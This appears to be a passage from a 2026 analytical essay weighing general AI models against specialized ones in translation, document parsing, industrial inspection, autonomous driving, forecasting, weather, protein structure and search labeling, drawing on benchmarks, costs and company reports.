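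LlamaParse, in its most capable setting, had the highest score on a benchmark from LlamaIndex, the company that sells it. It scored 90.1 at 2.8 cents a page, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7 at 6.5 cents. Charts account for about 3.1 points of the 4.4-point lead. Doulcet and colleagues note that several systems in their default settings described charts instead of extracting the data, so better instructions might close part of the gap. Claude scored higher on plain text, 92.7 to 90.3, and the two were almost level on tables. Commercial parsers may also call general models, so LlamaParse's lead doesn't necessarily come from a specialized model.

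A small model's main advantage is cost. According to *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), a document model with 4 billion parameters parses ten pages a second on one GPU, or about 860,000 a day. At \$2 an hour, a million pages would cost about \$56, compared with \$65,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. But a GPU rented all month costs \$1,460 even when idle, so Claude would be cheaper for a company that parses fewer than about 22,000 pages a month.

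### Machine translation

Drexler used translation as an example of a bounded service. In December 2025, Google began using its general model, Gemini, to improve text translation in Google Translate. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that the rollout began in the US and India, with English and nearly 20 other languages. A February 2026 update added assistant-like features, according to Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026).

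Google wrote in 2026 that more than a billion people a month ask it for translations and that Gemini models now help run Translate, which covers almost 250 languages, though Gemini may not handle all of them. For live speech, Google uses a specialized version of Gemini that covers more than 70 languages, according to its *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. The service still performs a narrow task, but at least part of it now runs on a general model or a specialized version of one.

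Tencent still develops separate translation models. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compares them with general models and commercial services on four sets of translation tests. Language models scored the translations using two methods.

| System | Kind | TransRubric score | GEMBA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | General | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | General | 91.8 | 83.3 |
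| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | Translation | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | General | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion, no reasoning | General | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation service | 71.1 | 69.9 |

The strongest general models translate best when they reason before answering, which takes more time and computation. Among models that answer directly, Hy-MT3 does as well as a flagship general model. It also beats Qwen3.6 by 17 points on Tencent's measure, although both use about 3 billion parameters per token. Specialization therefore helps at a given size, as Drexler claimed, but a larger general model can match a smaller specialized one.

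Small gaps in such tables mean little. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning got the top TransRubric score, 94.1, but it was also one of the two judges. Claude ranked first under the GEMBA method, which used a different judge. Tencent found that its method agreed with experts' preferences between pairs of translations in 60% of cases. Ten trained annotators averaged 55%, so people often disagree about quality too.

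There is less evidence from human evaluation. Tencent reports that evaluators of video game translations found Hy-MT3 as good as or better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on all core measures, but the evaluation system came from the team behind Honor of Kings, one of Tencent's own games. The annual WMT contest is a better test because people evaluate its entries. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with a language model instead. Strong general systems came near the top and small open ones near the bottom. Human translations written from scratch ranked only 13.3 on average, while human-edited machine translations averaged 1.3. The model may rank polished text higher, or text that resembles machine translation, and only human ratings can settle which.

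### Text work that stays specialized

Very high volume is still a good reason to use a small model, as the social network's break-even shows. Small models are also useful for search, because a small encoder can compute the documents' embeddings in advance, and comparing a query with them is far faster than having a language model read every document.

Speech models on devices have to use little power, so a phone that listens all day for a wake phrase can't run a large model continuously. A model that draws one watt would empty a 15-watt-hour battery in 15 hours, while a detector that draws 10 milliwatts would use less than 2% of it a day. For heavier work, the phone can send the audio to a server. MacRumors' *Google Translate iOS App Gets Real-Time Headphone Translation* (2026) reports that Google's headphone translation runs in the cloud, which may put off people concerned about privacy.

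Banks and hospitals may need to keep documents on their own machines and reproduce a model's output years later. Valdes Gonzalez counts both abilities as advantages of small encoders, because a company can store the exact version it used. An open general model that the company runs itself has the same advantages, so these requirements favor local models, whether specialized or general.

Engineers can also make a general model work more like a classifier. A language model reads from left to right, so when it processes "Jordan" it can't use the next word, which might be "River". The method in *Just Pass Twice* (2026) gives the model the text twice, so that every word in the second copy comes after a complete copy of the text. The model then labels all the words in one pass, which is much faster than writing out a list of entities.

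### Why text is easier to absorb

Of the uses covered so far, text processing is the clearest case of general models replacing specialized ones. This is evidence against Drexler's expectation that separately developed systems would do most tasks, particularly since translation was one of his examples. The replacement is incomplete, because small models still process the largest volumes of text and domain models are still competitive in parsing and translation. But many of these small and domain models began as general ones, whereas the payment and ad models in earlier sections learned mainly from private records.

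General models are better suited to document processing than to tasks like predicting payment disputes because the answer is in the document. A new clerk can find the due date on an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier, but couldn't tell from a list of payments which ones customers will dispute next month. General models learn to read from public text, which also contains vast numbers of translations, summaries and labeled forms. The meaning of "due date" hardly changes from year to year, so these models don't need new labels every day.

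Some text tasks, such as spam filtering, are more like fraud detection. Spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, and the best evidence of a new campaign is often that thousands of users have just reported similar messages. An email provider has those reports and the sender's recent history, which are unavailable to a general model that sees only the message.

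## Visual inspection and perception

A general model that can read a scanned invoice can also describe a photograph of a metal part, but finding every scratch on the part is much harder. Small detectors trained for a specific inspection task still perform much better than prompted general models on the unusual images that factories produce. In automated driving, the taxi operator Waymo has replaced many separate perception models with a few large ones trained on data from its own fleet.

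### How a factory builds a detector

Suppose a company wants to find scratches and dents in metal housings as they leave a machine. Engineers first fix the camera at one distance, block out daylight and perhaps place a lamp at a low angle so that scratches cast shadows. Good housings then look almost the same in every picture, which makes defects much easier to detect. People draw a box around each defect in a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, and engineers train a small detector on these labeled pictures. For each new picture, the detector returns boxes, each with a defect type and a score between 0 and 1.

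The factory then has to decide how high a score must be before it rejects a housing. If $p$ is the true probability of a defect, rejecting is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_R}{C_R+C_M}$$

where $C_R$ is the cost of rejecting a good part and $C_M$ the cost of missing a defect. If these are \$2 and \$198, the factory should reject any housing with more than a 1% chance of a defect. Detector scores are rarely accurate probabilities, though, so engineers usually try several thresholds on labeled parts and compare the total costs. Here is an invented example with 100,000 housings:

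| Threshold | Defects missed | Good parts rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 300 | \$2,580 |
| Medium | 5 | 600 | \$2,190 |
| Low | 2 | 1,500 | \$3,396 |

The medium threshold is the cheapest here. The low threshold would be the right choice if a missed defect could injure someone, because each miss would then cost much more.

### Learning from good parts alone

A well-run factory produces few defects to train a model on. If one housing in 2,000 is defective and there are five equally common types of defect, engineers need about a million housings to collect 100 examples of each type. Anomaly detection avoids this problem by training the model only on images of good parts.

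One common method cuts pictures of good parts into small patches and stores an embedding of each patch. For a new part, it measures the distance from each patch's embedding to the nearest stored one, and the largest distance becomes the part's anomaly score. Engineers have to set the rejection limit based on the false-alarm rate per part, not per patch. If a picture has 1,000 patches and each normal patch has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the factory will reject almost 10% of its good parts.

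The method can find kinds of defect that nobody has seen before. But it detects differences whether or not they matter, so a drop of oil or slightly darker steel from a new supplier can trigger a false alarm. Engineers also can't estimate how many defects it misses until they have collected examples. The alternative, which *MAU-GPT* (2026) calls supervised anomaly detection, also learns from labeled defects.

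Newer methods need even less data from the factory. Few-shot methods use a handful of pictures of good parts, and zero-shot methods use none. The zero-shot method in *AnomalyVFM* (2026) beat the previous best by 3.3 percentage points across nine industrial benchmarks and matched leading few-shot methods. Zero-shot methods save most factories little work, because good parts are easy to photograph. They would be more useful to a workshop that makes one-off products.

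### What vision foundation models replace

Three kinds of vision foundation model are relevant to inspection, and they save different amounts of work.

Meta's DINO models learn from unlabeled images and turn a picture into embeddings. They don't name or locate objects, so engineers must still train a detector on top, but that detector needs fewer labeled examples. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) builds a small detector on DINOv2. Replacing an older pretrained network with DINOv2 raised the detector's score on COCO, a benchmark of everyday objects, from 51.6 to 53.6.

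Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) outline whatever object a user points to. In a factory they mainly reduce labeling work, since a worker can click on a dent instead of tracing it. The latest, SAM 3, also accepts a short phrase and outlines everything that matches, so it can work as a detector without further training if it recognizes what the phrase describes.

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture, such as whether a weld has a crack. They could replace both labeling and training if they were accurate enough.

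### Tests on unusual images

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built *Roboflow100-VL*, a benchmark that tests models on images unlike typical web photographs. They chose 100 datasets from a public platform run by Roboflow, a computer-vision company where several of them work. The datasets include X-rays, aerial pictures and factory parts, and together contain about 164,000 images and 564 classes. Many class names, such as "soft plastic" or a "block" in volleyball, are hard to interpret without context.

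Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP), which is 100 for a perfect detector. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and high and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, or 67%. AP combines precision and recall at ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, and this box would meet the lowest four.

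*DetPO* (Gare, Peri et al., 2026) compared models on 20 of the datasets. GroundingDINO, which is unrelated to Meta's DINO, detects objects from their written names. The last row shows the winner of a 2026 competition on the same 20 datasets, as described in *How ZERO Won the CVPR 2026 Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge* (Kim, 2026). Kim is the chief executive of Superb AI, the company that won.

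| Model | Use of labeled examples | AP, all 20 datasets | AP, industrial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | None | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| GroundingDINO | None | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A few in the prompt | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, optimized prompt | To improve the prompt | 26.3 | 23.3 |
| GroundingDINO, fine-tuned | 10 per class for training | 33.4 | 37.8 |
| Superb AI's ZERO, fine-tuned | 10 per class, plus machine-made labels | 53.9 | 64.4 |

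Gare and colleagues optimized a prompt by having a model review its own false alarms and missed objects and rewrite the class description. This helped overall but not on industrial images, where a different optimization method reached 32.7. Ten examples were still more useful for training a detector than for improving Gemini's instructions.

The competition winner also used general models, but only to prepare training data. SAM 3 and ZERO, Superb AI's vision foundation model, proposed boxes around unlabeled objects, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL named each object or rejected it. Superb AI then fine-tuned ZERO on the enlarged dataset. The final entry combined three versions of ZERO and processed each image at several sizes, so it would be slower in a factory than a single detector.

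An average can also hide failures that would make a model useless for inspection. In one dataset of fishplates, the metal bars that join two rails, an open version of Qwen3-VL labeled 98% of the sound fishplates as defective. With an optimized prompt and a second check of each box, it still recognized no more than 12% of them as sound.

These results probably understate what general models can do in an average factory. Robicheaux and colleagues left out datasets with common classes, so a task like counting boxes on a pallet would be easier. General models are also improving quickly. Given only class names, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.5 on the 20 datasets and Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9. Four or five more gains of that size would bring Gemini level with the 2026 winner, and newer general models have come out since the test. Gare and colleagues expected the next generation to overtake the fine-tuned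 GroundingDINO. But the best fine-tuned result has also risen, to 50.1 in 2025 and then to Superb AI's 53.9.

### More labels and faster models

Across all 100 datasets, GroundingDINO scored 15.7 without examples and 33.3 after fine-tuning on ten examples per class. In *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) improved the fine-tuning of an open version of the model and reached 41.9 with ten examples. A fine-tuned SAM 3 scored 35.7.

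The first few examples made a large difference on a separate dataset of steel surface defects. The version of GroundingDINO that Yu and colleagues used scored 1.2 without examples, while their method scored 15.5 with one example per class, 25.2 with five and 28.4 with ten.

Detectors do much better still with full training. Roboflow100-VL averages about 2,400 labeled objects per class, including those in the test images. Robinson and colleagues trained detectors on the full training sets and timed most of them on an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-center GPU. The last column is a rough estimate for the two-watt camera chip in the earlier example, based only on the amount of arithmetic.

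| Fully trained model | AP, all 100 datasets | Time per image on a T4 | Images per second on a two-watt chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, nano | 55.0 | 2.6 ms | about 230 |
| RF-DETR, nano | 58.6 | 2.5 ms | about 58 |
| RF-DETR, medium | 62.0 | 4.6 ms | about 23 |
| RF-DETR, largest version listed | 63.5 | 15.6 ms | about 5 |
| GroundingDINO | 62.3 | 310 ms | about 2 |

The smallest detectors score far higher than any model trained on ten examples. An AP of 62 also understates a detector's usefulness when the exact position of the box doesn't matter, such as when a factory only needs to know whether to reject a housing. The medium RF-DETR scores 88.1 if an overlap of 50% is enough.

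If ten housings pass four cameras every second, the cameras take 40 pictures a second. The medium RF-DETR would use less than a fifth of one T4 GPU's time to process them, while GroundingDINO would need 13 T4s. The real difference is probably smaller because GroundingDINO ran on slower software. The engineers also paused between pictures to keep the GPU from overheating, so a line that runs all day might not reach these speeds. Roboflow created both RF-DETR and the benchmark, although the other detectors were trained on the same data.

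Part of RF-DETR's design is also automated. During training, engineers randomly vary the image resolution, the number of layers and other settings, so one network learns to work in thousands of configurations. They can then pick the most accurate one that fits the time limit, usually without retraining. This is a modern version of the automated design search that Drexler cited in 2019.

Factories still use task-specific models for inspection. These often start from a shared foundation model, as Barnett expected, but each factory trains its model on its own defects and runs it separately. For low volumes or easily described faults, a general model may already be cheaper because it requires no labeling.

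### Driving

Drexler used a self-driving car as an example of a product made from many services. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry began this way, with separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo concluded that so many modules become unmaintainable at scale, and it now favors "fewer, high-capacity, specialized foundation models".

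Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a central model with three parts. An encoder supports quick reactions by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers). A vision-language model, trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, the encoder may find enough room to drive past, but the vision-language model can suggest turning around. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

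Waymo does not use the vision-language model to steer because it is too slow for real-time control and lacks spatial awareness. The full model is also too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into three large "teacher" models: a driver, a simulator that creates traffic situations, and a critic that evaluates the driving. It then distills each teacher into a smaller student model, and the student driver runs in the car.

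Waymo's fleet supplies much of the training data. A critic model flags poor driving in the logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the driving model on them. The driving model also learns by trial and error in a simulator, where Waymo tests new versions before releasing them to the cars. A developer of general models could not easily copy this process, since it has neither the cars nor their lidar records.

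Waymo's design only partly fits Drexler's doubts about using one undifferentiated system to drive. The company trains the parts together, so it can use an error in the planned path to adjust all of them. But the model also has to produce explicit objects and road layouts, which engineers can check and use in simulation. Waymo rejects pure end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it is hard to tell how they reach a decision. Waymo is also criticizing rival designs here, and one company's choices don't show what the rest of the industry will do.

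Before the car follows a planned path, a separate onboard validation system checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Like the runway monitor in the aviation example, this check is weaker if it makes the same mistakes as the system it monitors. Waymo's validator itself uses AI, and the company hasn't said how far it depends on the same perception as the driver. The driver, simulator and critic all come from one foundation model, so they may also share errors.

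In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A closed ramp can be empty and drivable, so a collision check would not reject it unless the system had also recognized the closure. The size of the recall illustrates the shared flaws that Barnett expected.

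At Waymo, a model specialized for driving has replaced many models built for single tasks. Gemini contributed general knowledge during training, and some of it probably remains in the cars, because Waymo says the onboard models mirror the structure of its large model. This knowledge provides hints about unusual scenes, while models trained on Waymo's sensor data handle immediate control.

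## Forecasting, scientific models and industrial control

Many businesses and public services depend on predicting measurements that change over time, such as a store's daily sales or the temperature over Europe. Large pretrained models have begun to replace older forecasting methods, but these are domain models trained on numerical data. General models mostly use the forecasts these domain models produce.

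### What a demand forecast needs

A store that orders ice cream needs to know how uncertain its sales forecast is. Suppose an unsold tub costs \$1 and a missed sale costs \$4. If $C_O$ is the cost of one tub too many and $C_U$ the cost of one too few, the best stock level $q$ satisfies

$$P(\text{demand}\le q)=\frac{C_U}{C_U+C_O}=\frac{4}{5}$$

The store should therefore stock up to the 80th percentile of demand, not the average. The forecast should also use events known in advance, such as promotions and holidays.

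Traditional statistical methods fit a separate small model to each product's sales. Simple exponential smoothing, for example, moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest sales. If the model moves 30% of the way, a forecast of 20 units followed by sales of 30 gives a next forecast of 23. A single boosted-tree model can learn from all products together. Engineers turn the sales history into a table, with columns for yesterday's sales, sales a week earlier, price and promotions.

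An undergraduate using boosted trees won the 2020 M5 competition, in which teams forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales of 3,049 products in ten stores. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner built 220 LightGBM models and averaged six of them for each forecast. The error was 22.4% lower than that of the best exponential smoothing benchmark, which most teams failed to beat. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products, the level at which stores have to order.

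### Pretrained forecasters

Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM can forecast time series that were not in their training data. Like TabPFN, they take past data as input and make predictions without changing their parameters. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a transformer with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion data points. The model rescales each series, divides it into patches of 32 time steps, and compares patches across time and across related series. For each future step, it returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Given a schedule of promotions, it can estimate from past sales how much promotions increase sales and raise its forecast for the planned days.

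*fev-bench* (2025) compares such models with others that engineers train on each dataset. The skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces the error of a simple baseline. These are results for probabilistic forecasts on the smaller version of the benchmark:

| Model | Kind | Skill score | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained on time series | 51.1% | 1.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | Pretrained on tables | 47.6% | 270 |
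| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained on time series | 44.0% | 5.2 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Trained on each dataset | 35.3% | 1,890 |
| AutoARIMA | Fitted to each series | 31.4% | 95 |
| LightGBM | Trained on each dataset | 24.0% | 7.7 |

In October 2026, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) announced a model that ranks first among pretrained models on this benchmark and two others. On an ordinary server processor, the smallest version forecasts a day ahead in 10 milliseconds and the largest in 140. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, found that giving their model information about the future raised its skill score by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks.

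LightGBM's low score may partly reflect how little work engineers put into each dataset, but tuning doesn't always help. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, tuned it on nine retail datasets. On grocery sales from Ecuador, its error fell from 0.922 to 0.580 in the periods used for tuning, but only from 0.576 to 0.573 in a later period. They recommend averaging LightGBM's forecasts with those of a neural network trained on the retailer's own data. The average had a lower error than either model alone in 22 of 27 comparisons. They ran the pretrained models as published, so their recommendation doesn't account for fine-tuning. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy, which suggests that a company's own data is still valuable.

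Pretrained models have a clearer advantage when a company has little time or expertise. Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* describes a version built into BigQuery, Google's database service, that lets analysts forecast without training or maintaining a model.

### Leaked and familiar test data

Most benchmarks consist of old public data, so a model's pretraining data may include the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites cases in which such leakage improved test scores by more than 50%. It also says that one hourly traffic dataset appears to be in both TimesFM's pretraining data and a benchmark on which TimesFM's developers reported results. *fev-bench* lists a training-data overlap of 5% for TimesFM-2.5, 30% for Salesforce's Moirai-2.0 and none for Chronos-2.

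When developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders have to infer what was in it from indirect signs. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) briefly fine-tunes a model on a dataset and measures how the model adapts. If the dataset was in the model's pretraining data, the error tends to fall unusually fast while the model's parameters change little.

Testing on new data is a more direct solution. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasters on data from 2026. Pretrained models won on five of seven groups of series. On Danish electricity, Theta, a simple statistical method, ranked first, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, no method was detectably better than repeating the values from a week earlier.

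The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the error of the best pretrained model, TimesFM-3, was 28% lower than that of the best classical method but only 11% lower than that of a small neural network trained on the same series. Page views also make up most of TimesFM's pretraining data. TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places above Chronos models on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places above them elsewhere. A model can't have memorized the answers to new test data, but it can still benefit from pretraining on years of similar series. A retailer whose sales don't resemble public data can expect a smaller gain.

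Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi mistakenly say that all the models came out before 2026, although Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. The later release probably had little effect on the Wikipedia result, because Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* gives November 2023 as the cutoff for the model's Wikipedia data, and the 2025 version of TimesFM did almost as well.

In the same test, pretrained models were overconfident. Their 80% intervals, which should contain 80% of outcomes, contained as few as 71% on average. A store that stocks to the 90th percentile of forecast demand expects to run out on 10% of days. If the interval covers 71% of outcomes and misses equally often on both sides, the store will run out on 14.5% of days.

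Prediction intervals can be much less reliable for longer forecasts. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested traffic forecasts up to half an hour ahead. At the longest range, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only 7% of outcomes. Chronos-2's coverage stayed within 6 percentage points of the 80% target. Companies can widen a model's intervals based on its past errors, but they first need a record of those errors.

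### Forecasting from news

Language models have become good at a different kind of forecasting, in which they read the news and estimate the probability of a single event, such as a port strike ending by Friday. Most of the evidence for such a question is in text. The M5 competition required forecasts of about 850,000 daily sales figures, one for each product in each store on each of 28 days, and most of the evidence was in past sales and prices. Success with news questions therefore doesn't show that general models have taken over demand forecasting. A retailer could, however, use a language model's estimate of how long a strike will last as an input to its demand model.

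### How AI weather models work

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air moves, heats and cools. An AI weather model learns these changes from past weather. It typically takes the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights around the world, now and six hours ago, and predicts the same quantities six hours ahead. Repeating this step 40 times, using each prediction as input for the next, gives a ten-day forecast.

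The training data come from a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physical model to estimate past weather everywhere, including places without instruments. Most AI weather models use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the first data from its successor are due towards the end of 2027. A common training penalty is

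$$L=\sum_i a_i w_i(\hat{x}_i-x_i)^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ and $x_i$ are the predicted and actual values of one quantity at one grid point, $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that quantity.

A model trained to minimize squared error tends to predict averages. If there is an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 42°C, its best forecast by that measure is 37.2°C, which gives no warning of 42°C. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts, and their training also rewards a realistic spread. Developers can also build in physical limits. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that such limits substantially improved forecasts of rain and snow.

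Machine learning weather models still depend on physical models for their training data and usually for their starting point, an estimate of the current weather. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the center makes this estimate by combining observations with a short-range forecast. The center is also testing a model that predicts directly from observations.

### AI weather models in operation

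ECMWF made the single-forecast version of its AIFS model fully operational in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration deployed a set of global AI models that December. The agency said in *NOAA deploys new generation of AI-driven global weather models* (2025) that one of them needed up to 99.7% less computing than its physical counterpart. Britain's Met Office says in *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* that it is developing a model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute.

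*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI system, AIFS, produces forecasts ten times faster than its physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. When ECMWF launched the single-forecast version of AIFS, it reported gains of up to 20% over physical models on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. But the 2026 comparison found that the physical ensemble was substantially better than the AI ensemble at every forecast range examined. Statistical correction, which adjusts forecasts for past errors, removed much of the difference. ECMWF runs both systems.

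AI weather models learn from past weather, but newer ensembles predict record-breaking conditions much better than earlier models that each gave a single forecast. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes an earlier study of three such single-forecast models, which concluded that they were structurally limited in predicting unprecedented conditions. According to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), 39–45% of record heat observations were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2.

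However, statistical correction of the physical ensemble reduced its misses to 9–16%, so the result doesn't show that AI models represent extreme heat better than physical models do. Counting misses only on days with record heat can mislead, because a model that always predicted a record would never miss one. WeatherNext 2 also beat the uncorrected physical ensemble on scores that penalize false alarms, which is stronger evidence.

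### Protein structure

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species. The related sequences contain clues about the shape because, when two positions in a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. The model learned from experimentally measured structures, with a training objective that penalizes errors in predicted atom positions. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid unit, and a final step can use a physical model to separate atoms that are too close together.

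*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold's results in a blind contest on protein structures that were not yet public, which avoided the leakage problem. The median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. It usually predicts one fixed shape, although many proteins change shape as they work.

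A chatbot is poorly suited to predicting protein structures because it would have to write the atoms' positions as text. A protein with 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms besides hydrogen, so the chatbot would have to write about 7,200 precise coordinates.

### Data-center cooling and fast control

A control model's decisions change the conditions it faces next. Google's cooling system, which Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different settings for the cooling equipment would affect future energy use. The system then picks the settings that use the least energy within safety limits:

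$$\min_a\ \hat{E}(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{g}_j(s,a)\le b_j$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the settings, $\hat{E}$ the predicted energy use, and each $\hat{g}_j$ a predicted quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit $b_j$.

The system discards actions if it has low confidence in their effects. The local control system then checks the chosen settings against limits set by the operators, who can take over at any time. Google reported average savings of around 30% in the energy used for cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports smaller energy savings in later tests at two outside facilities, about 9% at one and 13% at the other.

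These checks are possible because, as with the runway monitor in aviation, the model can only choose values for a known set of controls. A general model could also suggest settings every five minutes under the same checks, so for cooling, bounded outputs matter more than speed.

Plasma control needs both. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used a small neural network to hold plasma in place inside an experimental fusion device. The network read magnetic sensors 10,000 times a second and set the voltages of 19 coils each time. The 10-billion-parameter language model in the earlier cost example takes almost 7 milliseconds to write one token, which is about 70 control cycles. If a small displacement of the plasma doubled every 2 milliseconds, it would grow by 3.5% in one cycle but elevenfold while the language model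 wrote a token.

### General agents that call specialized models

A general agent can interpret a request, choose a scientific model, prepare its inputs and explain the result. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025), agents based on GPT-4o planned how to adapt four known nanobodies (small antibodies) to newer variants of the virus. The agents chose three specialized tools and wrote the code to use them. A protein language model suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each nanobody would bind to the virus, and the physical modeling program Rosetta estimated how strongly.

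The project produced 92 designs for laboratory testing. Two bound better to newer variants while still binding strongly to the original virus. This supports Drexler's claim that broad competence can come from combining services, although people supervised the project and did the laboratory work. A stronger test would be to have the same agents design nanobodies without the specialized tools.

Weather services are moving in the same direction. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the weather model is now in Gemini as well as Search and Maps. In *From question to forecast*, Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino (2026) describe how ECMWF is exploring ways that agent skills could help people find and use its data. An agent makes such models easier to use, but it can also use them incorrectly. If it labels weekly sales as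 daily ones, a forecasting model will still return nine plausible quantiles, and the store may order seven times as much ice cream as it needs.

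## General models as suppliers of labels, features and code for specialized models

A general model can help build a small specialized model that still makes the live predictions itself. The general model can label examples for the small model to learn from, turn text into embeddings that the small model uses as inputs, or write and test the small model's code.

### Labels for LinkedIn's search

LinkedIn has to judge whether a job posting fits a search such as "entry level data analyst". Clicks are an imperfect guide, because they favor popular results and rare searches get few of them. Experts judge fit better, but they can't grade millions of postings. Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how LinkedIn extends a few hundred expert judgments with a language model:

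1. Product experts write a rubric that grades attributes such as job title and seniority separately. A formula combines these into a score from 0 to 4. Postings that score 3 or 4 fill the main results, and the system suppresses those that score 0 or 1.
2. The experts grade a few hundred examples.
3. OpenAI's o3 grades the same examples using the rubric. The team studies each disagreement and corrects the rubric or the human grade where necessary.
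4. o3 grades a much larger sample of searches, and engineers fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 312,000 of these examples. Each judgment then costs 1/92 as much.
5. The 8-billion-parameter model grades the examples that train the small ranker used in live searches.

LinkedIn measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If both raters approve half of all postings, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement on 88.5% gives a kappa of 0.77. LinkedIn's version also gives partial credit for near misses.

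| Comparison | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| o3 with experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 8-billion-parameter model with experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For people search, o3's agreement with human grades started at 0.67. The first improvement, to 0.71, came from correcting human grades that differed from o3's. Le and colleagues say that o3 often found evidence in long documents that reviewers had overlooked. But agreement would also rise if experts accepted confident but wrong answers from o3. LinkedIn appears to have refined the rubric on the same small set it used to measure agreement, so agreement on new searches is probably somewhat lower.

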